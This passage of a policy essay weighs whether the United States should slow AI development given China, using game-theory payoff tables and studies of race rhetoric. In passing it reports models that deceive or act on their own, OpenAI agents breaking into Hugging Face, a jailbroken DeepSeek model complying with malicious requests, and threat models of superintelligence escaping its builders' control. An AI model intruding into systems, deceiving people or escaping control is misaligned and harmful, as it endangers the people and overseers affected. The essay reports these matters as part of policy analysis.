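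Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models. Anthropic suggests that the American lead could grow from several months to between 12 and 24 months if the government acted against both distillation and Chinese access to chips, but it does not separate the effects of the two measures. The distinction matters because a slowdown in American research would leave Chinese laboratories with less to copy but just as many chips. Counting the fraudulent accounts used for distillation would not settle the matter either, because the number of accounts is a poor measure of what a model learned from the answers.

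Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping people from copying its models. Ding doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books. That criticism is fair, but it isn't evidence of how much Chinese laboratories copy.

Anthropic's case has a tension in it, because the more Chinese progress depends on American models, the more alarming distillation is, but the less likely China is to race ahead during an American slowdown. Someone who wants to keep racing can answer that this dependence may not last. Chinese laboratories have talented researchers who could turn to original work if they had nothing to copy, and a model good enough to do AI research would help them whether or not an American model had taught it. If they have such a model before American developers slow down, the slowdown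 will do little to hold them back.

Leaders can also give followers less to copy without slowing their own research. Anthropic at first released Mythos Preview, its most capable model in April 2026, only to selected partners. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use, though they could still steal it. But if companies kept their models private, the public, and perhaps the government, would know less about what they had built.

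A slowdown by one company would have almost no effect on China, because Chinese laboratories could follow the other American companies instead. All the leading companies would have to slow down together to make a difference. China would then probably keep going more slowly than before, but nobody can yet estimate by how much. A modest slowdown therefore looks less damaging than a simple comparison of speeds implies, but a halt of several years still looks very risky.

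### Whether China would agree to slow down

Arms control has a mixed record. The Soviet Union cheated on the ban on biological weapons but accepted limits on nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why such agreements are rare. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but showing them that much may also reveal military secrets.

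This problem is smallest when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres visible to satellites, and because nobody can depend on a technology that does not exist yet. They accept that such a project could become harder to detect if developers learn to spread training over many sites or use fewer chips.

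Their first point is weaker now than it was in December 2024, when a superintelligence project seemed easier to distinguish from ordinary business. AI companies now use their commercial models to help build the next ones, often in the same data centres that serve their customers. Inspectors could still count chips and watch for very large training runs, but they would also have to find out how companies were using the chips.

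China might refuse any deal that left it permanently behind, since it would have little reason to sign one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect such a refusal and propose that the United States use the threat of "throttling" to win a deal that binds both countries. Anthropic believes that talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead. The two positions are compatible only if the United States is willing to bargain away some of its lead.

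Measures that protect the lead can also make an agreement harder to reach. Ding warns in ChinAI that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, particularly if chips turn out to be a good way to check what developers are doing. Inspectors could not use American chips to monitor a country that was not allowed to buy them. Ding concedes that the controls might still be justified.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close, through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay AI but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary. It could also start a war if one country wrongly believed another was training a forbidden model, or if better security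 left missiles as the only option.

It is too early to say that China would reject or break every agreement, but it is reasonable to doubt that China would accept the one most attractive to Americans, in which everyone stops while the United States is ahead.

### Whether a lead would last

The possibility of a decisive strategic advantage depends on self-improving AI, which might turn a small lead into an unbeatable one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest another possibility, that no single advance is enough. If AI capability were numbered in levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. It would then need a large lead, which it would have to build while its rivals copied or stole its advances and possibly bombed its facilities.

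Katzke and Futerman turn this into a dilemma. If Chinese spies can get into an American superintelligence project, China will keep up and the United States will gain little. If they cannot, China may conclude that it is about to lose its independence and attack before the project is finished. It might attack only data centres or chip factories, hoping that the United States would not start a nuclear war over them. The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which spies learn enough to reassure their government but not enough for China to keep up. Still, it shows that a bigger lead does not always make a country safer. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were nearing AGI.

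Military uses of AI may also take longer to develop than a lead lasts. Anthropic writes that a government could put a new capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI spreads about as slowly, a two-year lead in the laboratory would not win a war. Ding's history is a good guide to ordinary technologies, but he spends little time on the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which is the main reason to expect AI to be different.

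However, even a temporary lead can be useful. With help from Mythos Preview, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to find holes in American systems before anyone repaired them. A lead of a few months matters in this case, but only until the repairs are done. This justifies having certain defensive tools early, but it does not justify hurrying everything else.

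### Whether losing would be worse than hurrying

Deciding whether to slow down requires weighing a rival's victory against a catastrophe that might harm everyone. Suppose that hurrying makes the rival 20 percentage points less likely to win and a global catastrophe 5 points more likely. Hurrying is then worthwhile if the rival's victory would be more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who expects the catastrophe to be human extinction and someone who expects a very bad cyberattack may therefore disagree about hurrying, even if they have the same opinion of the Chinese Communist Party.

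Anthropic has good reason to fear the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI. It describes how Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to control ethnic minorities, and how China has exported such tools to other authoritarian governments. Cheaper and more capable AI would make this easier. But this evidence falls well short of showing that AI would lead to authoritarian rule around the world. Ding compares that fear to the old hope that the internet would bring democracy to China, which also overestimated technology's effect on politics.

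An American victory would carry political risks too. Whoever controlled an AI strong enough to defeat every foreign army would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that a few executives or officials could then escape the checks on their power, and that a rushed, secret project would make this more likely. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill of those few people. The comparison is therefore between a Chinese victory and an American one that might not preserve American democracy.

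Amodei believes Chinese projects would also be more likely to lose control of their AI. Bauschard accuses him of forgetting that danger when he discusses China and assuming that AI would obey the Chinese government, but the passage Bauschard quotes mentions both possibilities. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

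This is strong evidence that the Chinese model was easier to misuse, but much weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model can refuse to help criminals and still pursue goals that nobody gave it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI. American companies may well be more careful on the whole, but that advantage shrinks if they have to cut precautions to stay ahead.

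### What China's conduct can settle

People often answer the argument for speed by saying that China is not racing to AGI. The strength of that answer depends on what the United States would gain by racing alone. In each table below, the United States and China face the same choices. Higher numbers are better for the United States, and only their order matters unless the text gives a probability.

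The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3 | 1 |
| **The United States races** | 4 | 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for the United States in both cases. Proof that China was not racing would only show that the United States could win easily, so a strategist who accepted these payoffs could agree with everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says about China and still want to go faster.

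If a country would most prefer that nobody raced, it faces what game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 4 | 1 |
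| **The United States races** | 3 | 2 |

Now the United States should hold back if China does and race if China does, so evidence about what China will do matters a great deal. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, while at 40 per cent, holding back is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4.

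In a stag hunt, holding back is the best choice if the other side is likely enough to do the same, so even an uncertain claim about China's intentions can settle whether to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever China does, so getting both countries to hold back requires changing the payoffs, for example with an agreement that punishes whoever breaks it. Much of the public disagreement about whether China is racing is between people who assume different payoffs.

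### How losing control changes the table

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a country that races alone wins a prize. Katzke and Futerman doubt this. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could overwhelm the armies of great powers, and they argue that it could then also overwhelm the country that built it. For a country to gain such a lead before others could react, AI would have to improve extremely fast. Developers would then have little time to work out how to control each new version, which makes loss of control more likely.

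They give an example in which holding back still looks foolish. The United States could build superintelligence with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which the American government considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival takes the 10 per cent risk. But an agreement that reduced the 20 per cent to 5 per cent would make holding back the better choice, even though some chance of cheating would remain.

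Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at the stag hunt by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In the original game, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. They then raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate could make AI safer.

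Their first change makes a race look worse without giving anyone a reason to stay out of it, since 1 is still better than 0. The later changes provide that reason. They lower the prize for racing alone, partly because very fast progress might leave no human in charge of the winning AI, and raise the value of both holding back from 3 to 5. But that rise depends on successful cooperation, which their opponents think is impossible. Without the rise, racing alone and both holding back are worth the same, so a country has no firm reason to prefer either if its rival holds back.

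On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. On the numbers Katzke and Futerman use, the threshold is about 11 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to trust only the order of their payoffs. But the more both countries prefer to avoid a race, the less sure each has to be that the other will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough.

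Whether the danger changes the game depends on its size. In the first table, if the first country to race creates a risk of disaster that takes 1.5 points from each country, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 each gets when both hold back. If a second racer takes only another 0.5 points from each, both countries get 0 when both race, while a country that held back alone would get −0.5, so the game becomes a stag hunt. If the first racer's danger takes only 0.5 points from each, racing alone is still worth 3.5 and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

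The danger added by the second racer matters just as much. If it is also 1.5 points, the outcome where both race is worth −1, and a country does better by holding back even if its rival races. Many people who want to race assume that China's racing will create the danger anyway, so joining in adds little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think that situation is unrealistic, because no country is certain to race and each can influence the other.

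People who think developers can control AI fairly easily have no reason to accept either change to the payoffs. The disagreement is therefore as much about computer science as about China. Nobody has yet shown how to control a superintelligence, or proved that it can't be done.

### Buying time with a lead

Defenders of racing make a better case when they accept the danger and argue that a leader can use its lead to make AI safe, while two countries that are level will both cut corners on safety. Anthropic argues that close competition would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. The older model of trading safety for speed supports this argument, since a larger lead lets the team in front take more precautions.

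Amodei also thinks extra time is more useful now than it used to be. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. Studying their dangers then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Developers therefore already have the advanced models that safety research needs, which answers the argument that this research is a reason to hurry.

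Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that developing AI faster reduces the time for safety research that it is supposed to provide. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level before better ones replace them. Much of safety research also consists of tests for when a developer should stop. Those tests are of little use to a developer that feels unable to stop, so a country that races weakens the safety research it relies on.

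A leader can avoid this by racing until it is well ahead and then slowing down. But it has to recognise when it is far enough ahead and be willing to give up some of its lead. A government that believes any Chinese lead would be a grave danger may always find a reason to put off slowing down. Trump's refusal in September came when American companies were ahead and their own chief executives were asking to use some of that lead to slow down.

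A country's lead is also different from a company's. If American models are a year ahead of Chinese ones, but Anthropic is only a few weeks ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic can use that year to slow down only if OpenAI, Google and the others slow down too. This is why Amodei wants them to agree on a pace. Export controls can lengthen the American lead, but they don't make American companies wait for each other.

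## Does calling it a race help to start one?

Americans who argue about slowing down usually treat China's plans as a fact they have to discover. But those plans may depend partly on what Americans say and do. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race metaphor may be a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. The claim has four steps:

1. A leader says the country is in a race.
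2. The government spends more on AI, or restricts what its rival can buy.
3. The rival takes this as hostile and speeds up its own work.
4. The first country treats the rival's effort as proof that there was a race all along.

If all this happens, a false belief that a rival is racing can produce a real race, and anyone who checks later will find the rival racing even if it wasn't at the start.

The loop depends on a security dilemma, and AI lends itself to one. Outsiders cannot easily tell what a data centre is for or which country is ahead, so a cautious official in either country would plan for the worst.

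In a true security dilemma, however, each side mainly wants to be safe and misreads the other. The American AI Action Plan opens by announcing a race for "global dominance", and Biden's officials restricted chip exports to slow China down. A Chinese official who concludes that the United States wants to hold China back is reading American policy correctly. Part of the problem may be a conflict of aims, which gentler language would not remove.

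### Who uses the story, and what they ask for

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how technology companies use the story of an AI race with China. The paper found that companies and investors told the story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, usually while asking for something, such as export controls, military contracts or lighter regulation. One of the four described the research in Transformer.

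The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman warned in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". This is an early example of a company using the idea of a race, but it is poor evidence that the idea works, since at least one official came to see the warning as a sales pitch.

Other companies later cited China when they asked Washington for money or lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that this was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same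 period Scale won a $249 million contract and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. OpenAI's 2025 suggestions for the government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data.

The Pentagon figures are what one would expect if the lobbying worked. But the request would also have grown if generals had found AI more useful, or had worried about China regardless of what Palantir said. A record of what companies said is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Ó hÉigeartaigh had called the race a fiction before this study, so he was not neutral, though that does not change the record of who said what.

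CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, measured how often the press described AI as a contest between countries or companies. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019, counting phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They then sorted the uses by whether the writer or speaker wanted to change something, explain the state of the world, or criticise the language itself.

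The number of articles with competitive language grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan. So talk of a contest over AI did not begin as a reaction to that plan. Some of the 2015 articles may have been reporting the warning in the researchers' open letter on autonomous weapons, published that year. Most uses of competitive language were explanations, but the Americans who most often used it to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department, which fits the lobbying that Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors describe. CSET called these findings provisional, and they don't show whether the calls for change succeeded.

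The evidence that belief in a race affected policy is better for the Biden administration. Axios reporters who spoke to Biden's senior officials concluded that every move on AI "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". But these officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest, and someone with that fear could have restricted chip exports without ever using the word "race".

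The Trump administration kept the phrase but allowed more chip sales to China, and Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to the race while asking for opposite chip policies. Since the phrase is equally compatible with opposite policies, it cannot determine which one a government chooses. It could still make governments more willing to counter China and less willing to cooperate with it.

### The phrase as an argument against regulation

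Speakers are more consistent when they discuss regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. OpenAI, for example, warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

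SB 1047 did not become law, but its opponents had other arguments too, so talk of a race may not have decided the outcome. In another prominent case, such talk was not enough to get a law passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the arms race to China. A trade group's leader called the ban "important in the race against China", but Congress did not enact it.

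A remark by Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, is stronger evidence. Arbel and Tokson report that he ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of systems, saying that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He added that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Hegseth had the power to act, and he gave the race as his reason for accepting a specific danger. President Trump's refusal in September to slow down is similar. But either man might have wanted the same policy without China, since the administration also favours deregulation in fields where it has no foreign rival to cite.

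Abiri concedes that this kind of argument is older than the AI race. Technology companies were already telling governments that rules would make them less competitive. If nobody could mention China, they would probably talk about jobs and innovation instead. Arbel and Tokson say that a race may put real pressure on a laboratory or may give it "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. In the second case, removing the alibi would not make the laboratory more careful.

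Opponents of regulation also cite China's AI rules as an example to avoid, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that regulation would make America lose the race to China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes an "AI nationalism" that presents American companies as carriers of American values. One speaker cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". But if China regulates its own AI, America would not necessarily lose the race by regulating too. The two arguments are compatible only if China's rules slow its companies less than American rules would slow American ones, which depends on what the rules require.

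Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. For that to be so, deregulation would have to produce a lasting lead, existing rules would have to slow companies down considerably, and the gain in security would have to exceed the added danger. Abiri rejects all three claims, arguing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and that clear rules can encourage investment by telling companies what they are liable for. The shrinking gap is a good reason to doubt that a few months of extra speed would matter for long. The argument that rules encourage investment applies less widely, since much of the research behind it concerns environmental standards, which can create a market for cleaner cars. A rule that holds back a model for three months of testing may be worthwhile,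 but it still delays the developer.

### How China takes it

American talk can help to start a race with China only if it changes what people in China do. Chinese state media do notice it. Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) accused the United States of updating its old "China threat" story for AI. But the article also complained about actions that would have caused offence whatever the competition was called. The Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from government devices, and the government had just added 80 companies to its export control list.

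Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for a conference in July 2025 when the White House released the AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, reported second-hand, but it is the most direct evidence that the wording itself can do harm, because the participant was describing how the phrase weakened people in China who might have slowed things down.

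In an experiment for *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) randomly assigned some Chinese internet users to be reminded of US-China competition in AI and others to be reminded of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies and more likely to think that data was important for Chinese companies' success in AI. The first effect was clearest among men and university graduates, which Lee and colleagues attribute to nationalism.

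In the experiment, rivalry talk led people to give up some protection for the sake of the contest, an effect in the direction the critics fear. But willingness to hand over data is very different from a government's decision to race to AGI. The experiment also reminded people of real events, and it did not test whether "race" has more effect than a milder word.

China has reacted much more strongly to American chip controls. A researcher writing for Harvard Kennedy School says the controls created an acute "sense of urgency" there. Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from less than 10 per cent before the 2022 controls to nearly 50 per cent three years later. DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less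 certain, and that Chinese companies adapted by using permitted hardware, more efficient models and better software.

There is good evidence that American restrictions increased Chinese effort, at least for chips. But they would probably have had the same effect if Washington had described them as ordinary trade policy. The restrictions also took away some of what Chinese companies needed to catch up, even as they gave them a stronger reason to do so.

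Chinese leaders may care more about their country's position in AI than about whether Americans call the competition a race. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth, depending on how leaders see China's technological and economic position. If this is right, a new American model that is plainly better than anything in China could affect Chinese policy more than a speech about winning a race.

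### DeepSeek as proof

In the last step of the loop, each country treats the other's response as proof. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) examines how people talked about DeepSeek in the months after it released its R1 model in January 2025. It compares statements by the American government, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

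DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened so that it could legally sell it in China. This is what the four groups mostly made of that chip:

| | Officials or state media | Online public |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A point of control that was leaking | A reason to watch Nvidia's share price |
| **China** | A blockade that had failed | A sign that China still depended on Nvidia's software |

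A House committee took DeepSeek's success as a reason to enforce export controls more strictly, and accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around them. Xinhuanet took it as proof that the controls could not hold China back and only forced Chinese companies to innovate. DeepSeek's R1 model also needed far less computing power than people assumed its American rivals had used. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more important to build data centres faster, though the same efficiency could have made people less eager to build them.

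Liu and Widder think claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which then become evidence for the race. Chip smuggling is an example, though not one they give. It exists only because the United States restricts sales. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* describes a 2026 hearing at which John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked why China was so desperate for American chips and concluded that the United States must keep "a decisive lead in the AI race".

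This is good evidence that officials fit new facts into their existing story. If they take DeepSeek's success as proof that controls are necessary, and would have taken its failure as proof that controls work, no result could count against the controls. But the study does not show that the race exists only in how people talk about it. R1 was a strong model from a Chinese company, and anyone who had believed that Chinese developers were years behind had good reason to reconsider. The online discussions also suggest that official language has limited influence, since many people on both sites were more interested in share prices and software than in national victory.

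### What surveys and experiments have tested

Researchers could test the phrase's effect by giving two groups the same facts about AI in the United States and China, calling the situation a "race" for one group and "competition" for the other, and asking both groups about speed and regulation. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the closest evidence, an American survey experiment run before ChatGPT was released. Every respondent first read that, according to leading analysts, "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short articles. Afterwards, everyone said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

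| Article's message | Person quoted | Effect on support for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead | A senior National Security Council official | Little |
| An arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk | Agreement fell by 27 per cent |
| An arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and AI should benefit everyone | Stephen Hawking | Little |

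The call to stay ahead had little effect, which is some evidence against the view that such messages easily build support for an arms race. But participants had just read about an arms race, and that may already have persuaded them. The result for the Musk article is hard to interpret because the Hawking article contained the same warning about war and did not have the same effect. The difference might come from Musk, from the rest of the wording, or from chance. Since everyone read the phrase "arms race", the experiment cannot show what effect the phrase itself had.

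Respondents who wanted cooperation were about as likely as anyone else to want more military AI. The correlation between answers to the two questions was −0.05.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined how people behave once they are in a race. Pairs of online participants played companies developing a technology. In each round they chose safe or unsafe development, after seeing the other's last move and how far each had got. The researchers varied the maximum risk of a setback from 10 to 90 per cent. Players who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. If merely being told that one is behind has the same effect, false alarms about China are dangerous. But these players really were competing and could see their true positions, so the experiment tested the effect of being behind rather than the effect of a claim that one is behind.

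Polls have measured how far Americans share the official view. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72 per cent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm using a different question, with 43 per cent saying that leading was extremely or very important. Pew also found that 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, although American companies have the best models. Years of warnings about losing may have contributed to that mistake, but the poll cannot show whether they did.

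Wanting to lead does not stop people from supporting rules. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom preferred stricter regulation even if China might take the lead. A year earlier, a poll by the same company found majority support for keeping the American lead and for stricter rules at home. The argument that regulation would help China has therefore not turned most voters against stricter rules. But support for rules might be higher if nobody had made that argument, and it may influence elected officials more than voters.

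### Speakers who profit from the claim

Many people who say there is a race stand to gain from it. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Wall Street analysts, "We are in an AI arms race" (quoted in Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race label "a critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government support.

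The claim may still be true, but an interested speaker's warning is weak evidence for it, because that speaker might have given the warning even if the claim were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a secret AGI project. A company that wants public money would warn of such a project 90 per cent of the time if it existed and 80 per cent of the time if it did not. After hearing the warning, the official should raise the estimate only to about 22 per cent. Satellite photographs or records of chip purchases would be far more informative.

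Lobbying by people who profit from a race therefore cannot settle whether there is one, but it helps explain how belief in a race could spread in Washington faster than the evidence for it. Rendall and colleagues think the situation resembles earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated foreign threats.

### Rivalry without the word

If everyone stopped saying "race" tomorrow, the United States and China would still want the same chips and still distrust each other's armed forces. Even Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy. RAND's poll suggests something similar about public opinion. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership in it but were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from how Americans see China in general, which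 a new word for AI competition would not change. Competition between companies depends on the phrase even less. Google, for example, declared its code red because of ChatGPT.

Words could still affect a close decision. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI, critics accused him of "schmoozing", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another nation set the global standard. Language like this makes it politically risky to be seen talking to the other side. But the risk evidently didn't deter Trump, who agreed with Xi a few months later to set up a channel on AI safety.

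Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that safety standards, a measured pace and international agreements are inconceivable while the only question is who finishes first. That is too strong, because someone can believe in the rivalry and still look for ways to limit it. In September, Dario Amodei asked for a slower pace and tighter chip controls against China in the same essay.

### Warnings about an arms race

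People have also used the language of rivalry to argue for restraint. The 2015 open letter warned of an arms race in order to prevent one. In the survey experiment, only a warning about an arms race clearly changed people's opinions, and it reduced support for military AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* uses the contest with China to argue for regulation. It recommends keeping American chips, cloud computing and models from helping China, because a larger lead would "create the strategic space to regulate domestically".

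On that argument, the rivalry is real but the usual conclusion about rules doesn't follow. This may persuade politicians who would ignore an appeal to cooperate. But it is also an argument for the controls that have spurred China to build its own chips, so acting on it could slow the race at home while speeding it up abroad.

A warning can also backfire, because someone who hears that an arms race is coming may try to win it. Much depends on what else the speaker says. The open letter called for a ban on certain weapons, which gave readers who took it seriously an alternative to a faster programme. If a politician says only that the country is in an arms race, listeners have to work out the response themselves, and many will decide, as Hegseth did, that the country should move faster.
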